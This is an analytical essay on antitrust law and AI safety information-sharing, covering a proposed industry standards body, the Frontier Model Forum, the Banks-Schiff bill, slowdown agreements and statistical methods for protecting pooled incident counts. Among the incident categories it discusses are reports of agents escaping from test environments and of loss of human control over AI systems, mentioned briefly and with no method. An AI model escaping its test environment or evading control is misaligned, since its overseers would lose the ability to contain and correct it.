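The newest proposal would have developers set up their own regulator. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported in September 2026 that the three companies had been in talks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that they were working together. The companies' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American stockbrokers.

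*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a later report that the three companies hope to launch the authority by early 2027. The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The developers first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. The comparison with FINRA is limited because federal law requires most brokers to belong to FINRA and a federal agency supervises it, while nobody has explained how the new authority would enforce its rules.

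*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article by 李 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the most detailed account of the plan and also draws on unnamed sources. The working group had not decided who could join, or whether the authority would run its own tests alongside CAISI's. It did not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that this would exclude competitors from writing the rules.

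This risk exists even if no one sees confidential data. Suppose the authority requires tests that cost $2 million for each model. That is 0.01% of revenue for a developer that makes $20 billion, but 20% for a start-up that makes $10 million. The tests might be worth the cost, but the start-up's competitors would have made that judgment.

If the authority also collected incident reports, it would hold confidential information from several rivals, so its choice of staff would matter as much as its rules. According to 李, one person being discussed as a scientific adviser, Paul Christiano, already advises CAISI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, though the group had not yet contacted some of the people under discussion. Someone in all three positions would need clear limits on what information they could take from one to another.

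On September 29 six companies, including Meta and xAI, also signed a White House accord. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* highlights a line saying that they will meet regularly to set safety standards. The published commitments do not name a body to run these meetings between competitors. The developers disagree about whether they need special antitrust protection for such work. Anthropic proposed a limited waiver, but OpenAI's Chris Lehane later said that developers did not need special protection, according to Business Today.

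### The pools beside Agri Stats

The table compares these arrangements with Agri Stats as it was before its settlement.

| Arrangement | Who contributes | Who operates it | Who receives the output | Form of the output | Access for others | Compared with Agri Stats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agri Stats | Meat processors | A private company | Mainly the processors | Detailed reports on prices, output and costs, with advice | None for meat buyers | |
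| Frontier Model Forum | Six developers | An association the developers fund and govern | The same six | Individual flaws, threats and capabilities; some shared tests | Planned for other frontier developers | Like: rivals exchange details that customers cannot see. Unlike: no prices or costs in its published categories |
| CAISI | Developers that agree to testing | The Commerce Department | CAISI; terms for others unclear | Test results for individual models | Unclear | Like: one body sees several rivals' secrets. Unlike: a government operator |
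| Gold Eagle | AI developers, infrastructure companies and others | Treasury, CISA and the Department of War | Software makers, system operators and federal agencies | Checked reports of individual flaws | Not open to the public at launch; later rules unclear | Like: checks and standardises data. Unlike: the data is about software, not the contributors' business |
| Mandatory reports | Developers that the laws cover | California and EU authorities | The authorities | Incident reports; a combined yearly report in California | Rivals do not receive the reports | Like: confidential data from rivals in one place. Unlike: compulsory, and runs one way |
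| Planned standards authority | Undecided | A private body without government oversight | Undecided | Standards and auditor certificates; use of incident reports undecided | Undecided | Like: rivals would deal with one private body. Unlike: it could set conditions for competitors |

The Forum is the closest match to Agri Stats, because the companies that contribute information also receive it and customers do not. Omeed Assefi called this pattern a red flag after the Agri Stats settlement. The Forum says some of its members' information is "too sensitive to release publicly". But it keeps jailbreaks from the public because somebody might use them, whereas Agri Stats kept its reports from restaurants because they would have bargained harder.

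That explanation fits jailbreaks well and attack methods nearly as well. It is weaker for information about copied models, where secrecy also protects the members' sales, and for the abilities of an unreleased model, which a competitor would want to know for reasons unrelated to safety. The Forum could not publish a working jailbreak, but it could open its guidance and some of its tests to outsiders, as Agri Stats now has to do with most of its reports.

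## Whether AI safety pools need legal protection, and what a government operator changes

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have shared safety information since 2025 without any special protection from antitrust law. A public dispute over whether they need it began on September 12, 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI developers to slow down together. He asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between developers, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said that his company, Anthropic and Google could work together on safety without a waiver. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the same day that he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for one, NDTV Profit reported.

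The dispute covers both sharing safety information and agreeing to slow down, and the legal risks of the two are very different.

### Sharing a warning and agreeing to slow down

Suppose the five jar makers all use a furnace lining that can crack and burn workers. If A discovers this and warns the others, each can inspect its own furnaces and decide what to do. Output may fall during repairs, but the firms have made no agreement about output, and one that finishes early can sell more jars. If the five instead agree to run their furnaces at 70 percent until someone invents a better lining, output falls from fifty million jars a month to thirty-five million. Food producers then compete for fewer jars and the price rises, even if the jar makers sincerely care about their workers.

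Holland & Knight describes three steps proposed in Amodei's essay. First, independent evaluators would work inside each company with the access of an employee. Anthropic committed to this on its own, so it needed no agreement with its rivals. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common checkpoints. For instance, a model that could exploit software flaws by itself would have to pass certain safety tests before its developer went further. The developers might also limit the computing power they use for training, or the use of AI to improve AI. Third, other governments would join. The law firm warns that a court could treat agreed limits on development as a restriction of output, which is normally illegal per se. It thinks companies would be in a much better position if they invested jointly in safety research and each set its own timetable.

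Wanting to protect the public is a weak defence for an agreement of this kind. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped engineers from discussing prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The engineers' society argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap work and dangerous buildings. The Court refused to weigh this argument, because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition produces better goods as well as lower prices. Anyone who thinks their industry is an exception has to persuade Congress. The ruling is much less of a problem for a data pool, because its members need not claim that competition is dangerous. After A's warning, the jar makers still compete, and their furnaces are safer.

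Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes a good case that some delays would still be useful. Suppose several developers have comparable new models, and each would like to give the government 90 days to test its model before release. A developer that waits 90 days while its rivals wait 30 reaches customers two months after them, so each will wait only if the others do. Delaying a release to make a model harder to copy has the same problem, since a copier needs access to only one of several similar models. But courts also look for firms acting only if their rivals do when they decide whether a hub-and-spoke conspiracy has a rim, as with the jar makers' increase to $220.

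### The subscribers' suit

On September 18, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the four companies agreed to slow development, which makes a subscription worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They date the agreement mainly to September 12, when Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly backed Amodei's proposals. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described the pressure not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global effort.

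According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", but they do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their argument is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers.

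The subscribers would probably find it harder to prove that the companies agreed. A company can praise a rival's proposal in public without promising to carry it out. In 1934, eight film distributors also received a common proposal, but all of them then wrote it into their contracts. The subscribers would need similar evidence, such as several developers postponing models in a way that made sense only if the others did the same. They would also have to show what they lost, and a person paying $20 a month for a chatbot cannot easily prove how much better it would otherwise have been. Even if the subscribers win, the ruling may have little effect on a pool that exchanges jailbreaks and incident reports and leaves each member to set its own release dates.

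### What legal doubt costs a safety pool

The strongest argument for protecting the exchange of safety data is that the need for legal review discourages it. A researcher who finds a flaw that probably affects rivals' models has to ask a company lawyer before calling them. The lawyer's answer depends on the facts of each exchange and takes time to work out. Lawyers also get little credit for an exchange that goes well and a lot of blame for one that ends in court. As a result, busy researchers stop asking. Just Security adds that start-ups may find legal review harder still because they have less money for it. Its article is by advocates who drafted an earlier proposal for legislation and advised the sponsors of a bill now in Congress, so they have a stake in the argument.

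Their best evidence is testimony by the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, that antitrust law had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, or model copying, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, reports Anthropic's finding that Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That is an average of fewer than 700 per account, which an ordinary heavy user might also reach, so developers have reason to share information.

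*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) offers another possible example. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 but included only models they had already released, perhaps because sharing unreleased ones would have drawn regulators' attention. They may also have had commercial reasons, since neither company would want a rival to study its next product.

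Officials who disagree about much else in antitrust have opposed an exemption. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who led the FTC and the Antitrust Division under President Biden, both think existing law is adequate. Kanter, quoted by a law firm on Mondaq, argues that genuine collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work." Lehane noted that airlines have long helped each other with safety.

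Ferguson went further and called the combination of regulation and an antitrust exemption "moat-digging". If the leading developers help write rules that every developer must follow, and an exemption lets them settle among themselves what those rules should require, they could choose tests that they already pass and that a challenger would struggle to afford. Something similar happened in 1980, when makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who voted down a proposal to allow plastic conduit in the association's model electrical code. The steel makers said that plastic would give off toxic fumes in a fire. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the steel makers were not immune from antitrust liability. PYMNTS reported that some smaller technology companies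 have also questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the biggest AI developers.

The two sides largely agree about sharing jailbreaks or attack patterns. Just Security accepts that existing law presumably allows some of it, and the Forum's members have exchanged jailbreaks despite their lawyers' caution. The two sides differ mostly over how much harm the remaining legal doubt does. Meserole's testimony shows that it does some, but his clearest example is the failure to discuss countering distillation. Countering it together would probably mean jointly refusing to serve some customers, which carries the same boycott risk as the toy case, so the lawyers may have been right about the law.

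### The Banks-Schiff bill

On July 23, 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would let companies exchange information or assistance about a list of serious risks, including help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control over an AI system, and the theft or copying of models by a "covered nation" (China, Russia, North Korea or Iran). It would also let companies agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI to reduce the same risks, if they first notify the head of the Antitrust Division in writing.

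Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and, except to an insubstantial extent, only to address a listed risk. A company that receives information would also need internal controls on using it for other purposes. Google and the Software & Information Industry Association support the bill, according to their statements published by Senator Jim Banks's office (2026).

For a safety pool, the exemption's main weakness is that it would be an affirmative defence, which a defendant has to raise and prove after being sued. The plaintiff would probably demand the company's internal messages to establish its purpose. The bill would therefore reduce the chance of losing a case more than the cost of fighting one. The exclusive-purpose test could also be hard to meet for distillation, which Schiff's office presents as the main reason for the bill, because a plaintiff would argue that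 protecting its own sales was a substantial part of a developer's reason for stopping a copier.

The list of risks also leaves out many incidents a pool might want to collect. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself causes serious harm but fits none of the categories. To get the bill's protection, a pool would have to separate these reports from reports about weapons or loss of control, or accept that ordinary law applied to them.

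The clause on delays is much looser than the clause on information. Companies would need neither approval nor a waiting period, so they could send the notice and begin the delay on the same day. The government could not make the notice public. The express statement that price-fixing, boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information remain illegal applies only to the clause on information, although Schiff's office lists the first two without making that distinction. Price-fixing would fail the exclusive-purpose test anyway, but a joint refusal to supply a group of customers might pass it.

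If companies proved their purpose, the Justice Department could stop a delay only by showing that it was likely to increase the listed risks overall. Evidence that customers were paying much more for worse products would not be enough. Just Security considers abuse of the bill highly unlikely. That seems right for information sharing, but the protection for delays depends heavily on companies' motives, which are hard for the Department to check without their documents.

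The bill's supporters tried to pass it as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption there, and a source told NDTV Profit in September that the Banks-Schiff text was part of the bill. The House had passed its own version on July 22, the day before the senators introduced theirs, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, so the two chambers still had to agree on one text. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in early December that congressional leaders were about to release that text, but until they did, it was unclear what would happen to the exemption.

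Some companies wanted more than the bill offered. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI developers had approached Congress and federal regulators by early October about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

### What the Justice Department has said

The Justice Department has been more open to guidance than to an exemption. In March 2026 Omeed Assefi repeated his call for clear guidance (Eichelberger 2026, *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says*). In April he told a conference that he wanted America to be a giant in AI but did not want companies to break the law through information sharing and collaboration (Semafor 2026, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*). By September Stanley Woodward was running the Antitrust Division and considering guidance on AI safety. He said that any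 developer with a concern "would get a meeting".

Woodward alluded to the 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity from the Department and the FTC. Companies had been reluctant to tell competitors about cyberattacks because lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies replied that the law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing. They were referring to technical details, such as malware signatures, which they distinguished from prices, costs, output and business plans. A similar statement could readily cover jailbreaks, attack methods and reports of agents escaping from test environments. It would need further rules for release dates or the abilities of an unreleased model, because those are also business plans.

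The 2014 statement suggests that officials can reassure companies without new legislation. But in 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempted the sharing of cyber threat information from antitrust law, partly because a statement by federal officials could not prevent private plaintiffs or states from suing.

In November, most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, although many wanted guidance. One wanted companies that request business review letters to get prompt answers. Another supported guidance because it is easier than a statute to amend or withdraw when technology changes, but that also makes it less reassuring. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the Antitrust Division's previous head left in February, and President Trump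 nominated Adam Candeub to lead it in July. A company that relied on Woodward's view could therefore soon have to deal with another official's view.

### Whom each route binds

Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The table compares how far the main options restrain each possible plaintiff.

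| Route | Federal agencies | States and private plaintiffs | Protection for an agreement to slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law, with no filing | Free to sue | Free to sue; private plaintiffs can claim triple damages | None |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department states its present intention and may change its mind | Free to sue | Only if the Department clears the plan |
| Policy statement like that of 2014 | Both agencies state their present intentions and may change their minds | Free to sue, though a judge may find the statement persuasive | Only if the agencies include it |
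| Notice under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Can sue, but under the rule of reason | Can sue under the rule of reason, for actual damages only | None |
| Banks-Schiff bill, if enacted | Cannot stop conduct with a proven safety purpose unless it increases the listed risks | Lose if the companies prove their purpose | Yes, after notice to the Department |
| Agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act | Lose if the companies kept to the approved agreement | Lose on the same condition | Yes, if the Attorney General approves |

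Under ordinary law, a pool of technical warnings has a good defence because recipients learn little that would help them predict a rival's prices or products. Its members would still have to pay legal costs if somebody sued.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act may already give AI safety pools some protection. Congress passed the original law in 1984 to encourage competitors to do research together. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason, and the definition of a joint venture includes testing and the exchange of research information. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, not triple damages. These limits also apply to similar claims under state law. The Act does not cover agreements that restrict output, or exchanges of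 prices and costs that the research does not reasonably require.

A Just Security article argues that the Act is generally of little use to AI developers because researchers need to collaborate quickly and informally. This objection is fair when two engineers want to telephone each other about a flaw, but weaker for a standing pool, whose members can sign one agreement, file one notice and exchange thousands of reports under it. Felstead suggests that Congress could also amend the Act to allow temporary pauses in response to specific dangers, such as a newly discovered weakness in a model. That would put slowdowns and research under one law, although the reasons for letting companies do research together apply much less to a joint decision to produce less.

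The objection to business review letters is also that they are slow, often taking months. But the delay is partly the agencies' choice. In March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer requests about public health projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information. On April 4 the Department cleared a plan by five medical distributors to work with the government on getting masks and other supplies to hospitals. A safety pool could describe its categories of data, its members and its rules in one request, so it would not need a new letter for each jailbreak.

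Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers the strongest protection now available, but the government has to take the lead. The 1950 Act gives the president powers over industry for national defence, which includes protecting critical infrastructure. Under section 708 the president, or an official acting for him, must first find a direct threat to national defence or preparedness. Officials then call and chair meetings with the companies, publish notice of the meetings and keep a transcript. Before the agreement takes effect, the Attorney General must consult the FTC's chairman and find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve its purpose. Companies that keep to the agreement have a defence against federal antitrust claims and similar state ones, unless the plaintiff shows that they acted in order to violate the antitrust laws.

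The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 in August 2020 for an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies. An agreement on AI agents that break into computer networks might also qualify, but reports of a chatbot giving bad medical advice would be much harder to fit under the section. The procedure is slow at first, but it makes officials examine a plan before companies act on it, which the Banks-Schiff bill would not. Section 708 also requires an administration that wants an agreement. In September, NDTV Profit reported that Trump had dismissed existential fears about AI as "a hoax".

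### Why official approval did not help the oil companies

A government operator may not remove the need for legal protection, because companies have relied on official support before and still lost an antitrust case. In the early 1930s, new oil fields in East Texas produced so much oil that the price of petrol collapsed. Small refiners with nowhere to store their surplus sold it for whatever they could get. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let industries draw up codes of conduct with government approval, and federal officials wanted petrol prices to recover. In 1935 the major oil companies arranged for each to buy surplus petrol from particular small refiners, whom they called their "dancing partners". Prices rose on the open market and at the many petrol stations whose supply contracts followed the market price.

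The government prosecuted the companies for fixing prices. The companies argued that officials had known about the purchases and encouraged them. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940). Justice Douglas wrote that the companies would have gained no immunity even if officials had "winked at" the programme. Congress had required formal approval for immunity under the 1933 law, and the companies never obtained it. The purchases also continued into 1936, after the Court had struck down the system of codes in May 1935, so no law could have protected the later ones.

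The same reasoning applies if an official chairs a meeting of AI developers or invites them to work out a common release schedule. Amodei suggested that the government might mediate such talks or at least enable them. Mediation could keep the talks away from prices and product plans, but only Congress can exempt the resulting agreement from the Sherman Act. Six developers signed a White House accord in September 2026 that promises meetings, but it does not protect an agreement they make there.

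Immunity arises in a few situations. Congress can grant it to companies that meet a statute's conditions, as it did for cybersecurity in 2015. Courts occasionally find that a federal regulatory scheme conflicts so clearly with antitrust law that Congress must have meant the scheme to displace antitrust law. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out an antitrust suit over share offerings because securities regulators closely supervised the banks involved. Private companies acting under state law are immune only if the state has clearly expressed a policy of displacing competition and actively supervises what they do. Companies may also lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors, which may be why the subscribers do not object to developers asking Congress for regulation.

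In *U.S. Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the Postal Service was part of the government and so could not be a defendant under antitrust law. CAISI, which tests developers' models, is also part of the government and should have the same protection. The developers that send it data are private companies, so a plaintiff could still sue them over any agreement they made with one another.

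### What changes when a public body runs the pool

The main legal advantage of a government operator is that companies need not agree on anything among themselves. If a statute requires every developer to report serious incidents, the developers have not agreed to exchange data, so a plaintiff cannot bring a stand-alone information-exchange claim over the reports themselves. Even a voluntary system avoids most of the risk if data goes only to the government. The House version of the defence bill would set up a programme of this kind within the Defense Department to track incidents and weaknesses in the AI systems it uses, according to MeriTalk.

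Unlike the Frontier Model Forum, a public operator does not depend on contributors for fees or board members. But developers may have more to fear from a government operator, since a government can impose penalties and export controls. Documents held by a federal agency are also subject to the Freedom of Information Act. The Act exempts confidential business information, but a developer would have to trust the agency to apply the exemption properly.

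A government operator loses most of its advantage once it sends information back to the companies. A warning about a new kind of jailbreak would be as harmless from a government as from the Forum. But figures on each company's sales or plans could do as much damage coming from a public body as they did coming from Agri Stats. The best-known example of a public body doing this involves an authority whose job was to promote competition.

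In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the actual prices that individual firms charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions. Sellers had been giving confidential discounts off their list prices, and the authority expected buyers to bargain harder once they could see the real prices. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination? A Concrete Case*, found that average prices for the reported grades rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year. Danish consumer prices were rising by about 2 percent a year at the time.

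The three economists concluded that neither a recovery in the economy nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the increase. They thought it more likely that publication had weakened competition because, as with the jar makers, a firm gains little from a discount that its rivals can quickly see and match. Concrete hardens too quickly to travel far, which limits a builder's choice of sellers, and the effect would probably be weaker in a market with dozens of sellers. The study does not show that the firms ever discussed prices, and they may not have needed to.

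In the Danish case, buyers could see everything that the sellers saw. The Supreme Court had counted such access in the flooring makers' favour in 1925, and the Agri Stats settlement now requires it for most reports. It was not enough in Denmark because the figures were fairly recent and identified each firm. A government test centre could make a similar mistake by publishing how each developer's unreleased models had performed. A developer that learned its rivals were a year behind could postpone its next model or spend less on it. It would learn much less from an incident report, even one that named the other developer.

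## How much a pooled figure reveals when few firms contribute

Releasing only a combined figure reveals less than the Danish authority's list of concrete prices did, but how much less depends on how many firms contribute and how unequal they are. Most methods of protecting such figures come from official statistics, where hundreds or thousands of firms may contribute to a figure, whereas the Frontier Model Forum has six members.

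### What the second-largest firm can work out

Suppose five AI developers, Ash, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood and Elm, had 40, 12, 9, 3 and 1 safety incidents last year. They report these counts to an aggregator, which publishes only the total, 65.

Birch can subtract its own 12, which leaves 53 for the other four, so Ash had at most 53. If Birch also knows that only Ash had more incidents than it did, the three smaller developers had at most 12 each, and Ash had at least 17. That range is wide, but Birch works in the same industry and hires people from its rivals. If it can guess that the three smaller developers had between 10 and 16 incidents in total, it can place Ash between 37 and 43.

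Firms can estimate a rival's count more closely by sharing their own counts. Birch and Cedar can subtract their combined 21 from the total, which gives a ceiling of 44 for Ash, only 10 percent above its true count. If Dogwood joins them, the ceiling falls to 41. If only Ash, Birch and Cedar had contributed, for a total of 61, any two of them could have worked out the third's count exactly.

Rivals may not often combine their figures in this way. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a technical guide for statistical offices, suggests that a financial adviser who works for several of them is more likely to do so. Agri Stats's account managers are in a similar position. Public disclosure can also reveal a firm's figure. If the four larger developers each announced their own counts, anyone could use the pooled figure to work out that Elm had one incident.

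An incident count would not help Birch set its prices. If the five numbers were instead each developer's planned spending on chips next year, in billions of dollars, the same arithmetic would give Birch a good idea of how fast its largest rival meant to expand.

### Three rules from official statistics

Statistical offices mostly use three rules to decide whether a figure such as the total turnover of a region's mining companies is safe to publish. Ireland's statistics office lists them in its guidance (Linehan and Dineen, *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*).

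The minimum-contributor rule withholds a total if too few firms contributed to it. The usual minimum is three, so that no firm can find another's figure by subtracting its own. A minimum of five, which the health-care safety zone used, also stops three firms from combining their figures to work out a fourth's. sdcTools argues that minimums above three seldom make sense, because a statistical office can't know how many firms will combine their figures. A higher minimum seems easier to justify in an industry where a few competitors know each other well.

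The dominance rule withholds a total if the largest *n* contributors supply more than *k* percent of it. A cap of 25 percent on any one contributor is a dominance rule with *n* = 1 and *k* = 25. Ash supplies about 62 percent of the incidents, so the total of 65 would be withheld under this cap.

The p-percent rule asks how closely the second-largest firm could estimate the largest. If X is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions, the office withholds the total when

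X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

The left-hand side is the combined contribution of all firms except the two largest, which the second-largest firm cannot separate from the largest firm's figure. In the example it is 65 − 40 − 12 = 13, which is 32.5 percent of Ash's 40.

| Rule | Result for the total of 65 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| At least three contributors | Five | Publish |
| At least five contributors, none above 25 percent | Five, but Ash has 62 percent | Withhold |
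| At least three contributors, none above 70 percent | Five, and Ash has 62 percent | Publish |
| Two largest supply no more than 80 percent | Exactly 80 percent | Publish |
| p-percent rule with p = 25 | Remainder is 32.5 percent of Ash's count | Publish |
| p-percent rule with p = 40 | Remainder is 32.5 percent of Ash's count | Withhold |

The 25 percent cap is stricter than it looks. If no firm supplies more than a quarter of the total, the two largest together supply at most half, so the rest supply at least twice as much as the largest. The second-largest firm's ceiling on the largest firm's figure is then at least three times the true figure. But under this cap, a pool of firms as unequal as these five could never publish its total.

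The third line of the table uses the numerical limits in the Agri Stats decree, which are much weaker. Three processors that produced 70, 29 and 1 million pounds would meet them, and the second could work out that the first produced at most 71 million. Agri Stats may no longer name its contributors, but a processor that already knows its main rivals may not need the names.

A cap on any single firm's share can also fail when two firms contribute most of the total. The sdcTools guide gives the example of a total of 100,000 to which the two largest firms contribute 50,000 and 49,000. Neither firm contributes more than 90 percent, so the total meets a 90 percent cap, yet the second firm can subtract its own figure from the total and estimate the first firm's to within 2 percent. The guide therefore recommends the p-percent rule.

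An extension of that rule accounts for what the second firm already knows. If Birch can estimate the smaller developers' 13 incidents to within 20 percent, or 2.6 either way, it can work out from the total that Ash had between 38 and 42. An office that wanted to prevent firms from estimating each other's figures to within 10 percent would withhold the total.

The same guide says it is "absolutely essential" to keep the thresholds secret. Suppose the aggregator uses p = 30 and Birch knows this. Because the aggregator published the total, Birch can infer that the 53 incidents other than its own are at least 1.3 times Ash's count. Ash therefore had at most 40, which is its actual count. A government office can keep a threshold secret, but rivals who design a pool together will normally know its rules.

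### More than one figure

A total that is safe to publish alone may reveal one firm's data when published with other figures. Suppose the aggregator splits the 65 incidents into misuse (44), near misses (20) and agents that escaped from a test environment, and leaves the last figure blank because only one developer had such a case. Anyone can find the missing figure by subtracting 44 and 20 from 65. Statistical offices deal with this by withholding a second figure too, so the aggregator may have to withhold ordinary statistics to protect a figure on a rare and serious kind of incident.

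Summary statistics can reveal even more. Suppose the aggregator publishes the total of 65 and the median, 9. Birch had 12, so it knows that another firm had exactly 9 and that two firms had no more than 9 each. That puts Ash between 26 and 44. Now suppose the aggregator also publishes the standard deviation, 14.07, as many reports would. The only whole numbers that fit are 40 for Ash and 3 and 1 for the two smallest firms, so Birch can work out every number in the pool even though the aggregator published no individual firm's data.

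Changes in membership can also reveal a firm's count. If a sixth developer, Fir, joins in March and submits last year's count, and the aggregator corrects that year's total from 65 to 72, everyone can see that Fir had 7 incidents. A comparison between different years is less exact because the other firms' counts change too, but a jump from 65 to 150 would still suggest that Fir had many incidents.

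Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, measured how much releasing an average salary reduces an observer's uncertainty about the salary of one contributor, the target. They modeled this on studies of the gender pay gap in Boston, whose designers had recommended at least five contributors. They counted only bystanders, meaning contributors who are neither the target nor helping the observer. With five bystanders, the observer loses less than 5 percent of the uncertainty, and it takes 24 to get the loss down to 1 percent. If the study runs twice within a short time, the same limits require 7 and 33 bystanders, even when about half the contributors change between runs, which is the safest arrangement. If the second run leaves out only the target, it exposes the target's salary completely.

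If one member of a six-member pool tries to work out another's figure, only four other members' figures help to hide it. A firm like Ash is probably more exposed than the researchers estimated, because they assumed that all the salaries came from the same distribution, while Ash had more incidents than the other four developers combined.

### Hiding a firm in noise

An aggregator can also add a random number to each figure before it publishes it. Differential privacy is a way of calculating how much noise it needs. Let D and D′ be two versions of the data that differ in one item, M the random procedure that produces the published figure, and S any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair,

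P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets how strong the promise is. At ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with the item in the data as without it, so an observer learns little from the result about whether the item was there. To keep the promise, the aggregator usually adds noise drawn from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and peaks at zero. The scale of the noise is the largest change one item could make to the total, divided by ε, and the standard deviation is about 1.4 times the scale.

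The result depends on what counts as one item. If an item is a single incident, it can change the total by 1, so the noise has a scale of 1. The published figure would fall between 62 and 68 about 95 percent of the time, which is accurate enough for almost any purpose. But the guarantee covers only whether one particular incident took place. Birch can still subtract its own 12 and conclude that the others had about 53. For all 40 of Ash's incidents together, the factor of 2.7 becomes e⁴⁰, or about 200 million billion, which gives no protection.

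If the item being protected is a whole firm, the aggregator must first cap how many incidents any firm can add to the total. With a cap of 40, the noise has a scale of 40 and a standard deviation of about 57, while the total is 65. The published figure would be wrong by 28 or more half the time, and negative about one time in ten. The aggregator must also choose the cap before seeing the data, because a cap chosen to fit Ash would reveal roughly how many incidents Ash had.

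A higher ε reduces the noise but weakens the privacy guarantee. At ε = 10 the standard deviation of the noise falls to about 6, but some results could be 22,000 times as likely with Ash in the data as without it. Each further release also weakens the guarantee, so twelve monthly totals at ε = 1 together give only the guarantee of a single release at ε = 12. Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) advise on judging such guarantees in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, written for the US standards agency, NIST.

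More contributors would solve the problem, because the noise needed to hide one firm does not depend on the number of firms. With 500 developers and 6,500 incidents, a standard deviation of 57 would be less than 1 percent of the total.

Statisticians have looked for compromises that suit business data, where a few firms are far larger than the rest. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025) proposes hiding a firm's exact size rather than its presence, and treats two figures as close if their square roots are close. If the method made figures hard to tell apart when their square roots differed by less than one, Ash's 40 would be hard to distinguish from anything between about 28 and 54, and Dogwood's 3 from anything between about 1 and 7. This needs less noise than hiding Ash's presence, but the noise would still be large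 relative to a total of 65, and the method is meant for government statistics on large numbers of workplaces.

### Adding up numbers that nobody sees

Noise protects firms from people who read the result, while secure multi-party computation protects them from whoever does the sums. *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2011) describes a simple version. Suppose that Ash, Birch and Cedar have counts of 40, 12 and 9, and want to know the total without telling anyone their own counts.

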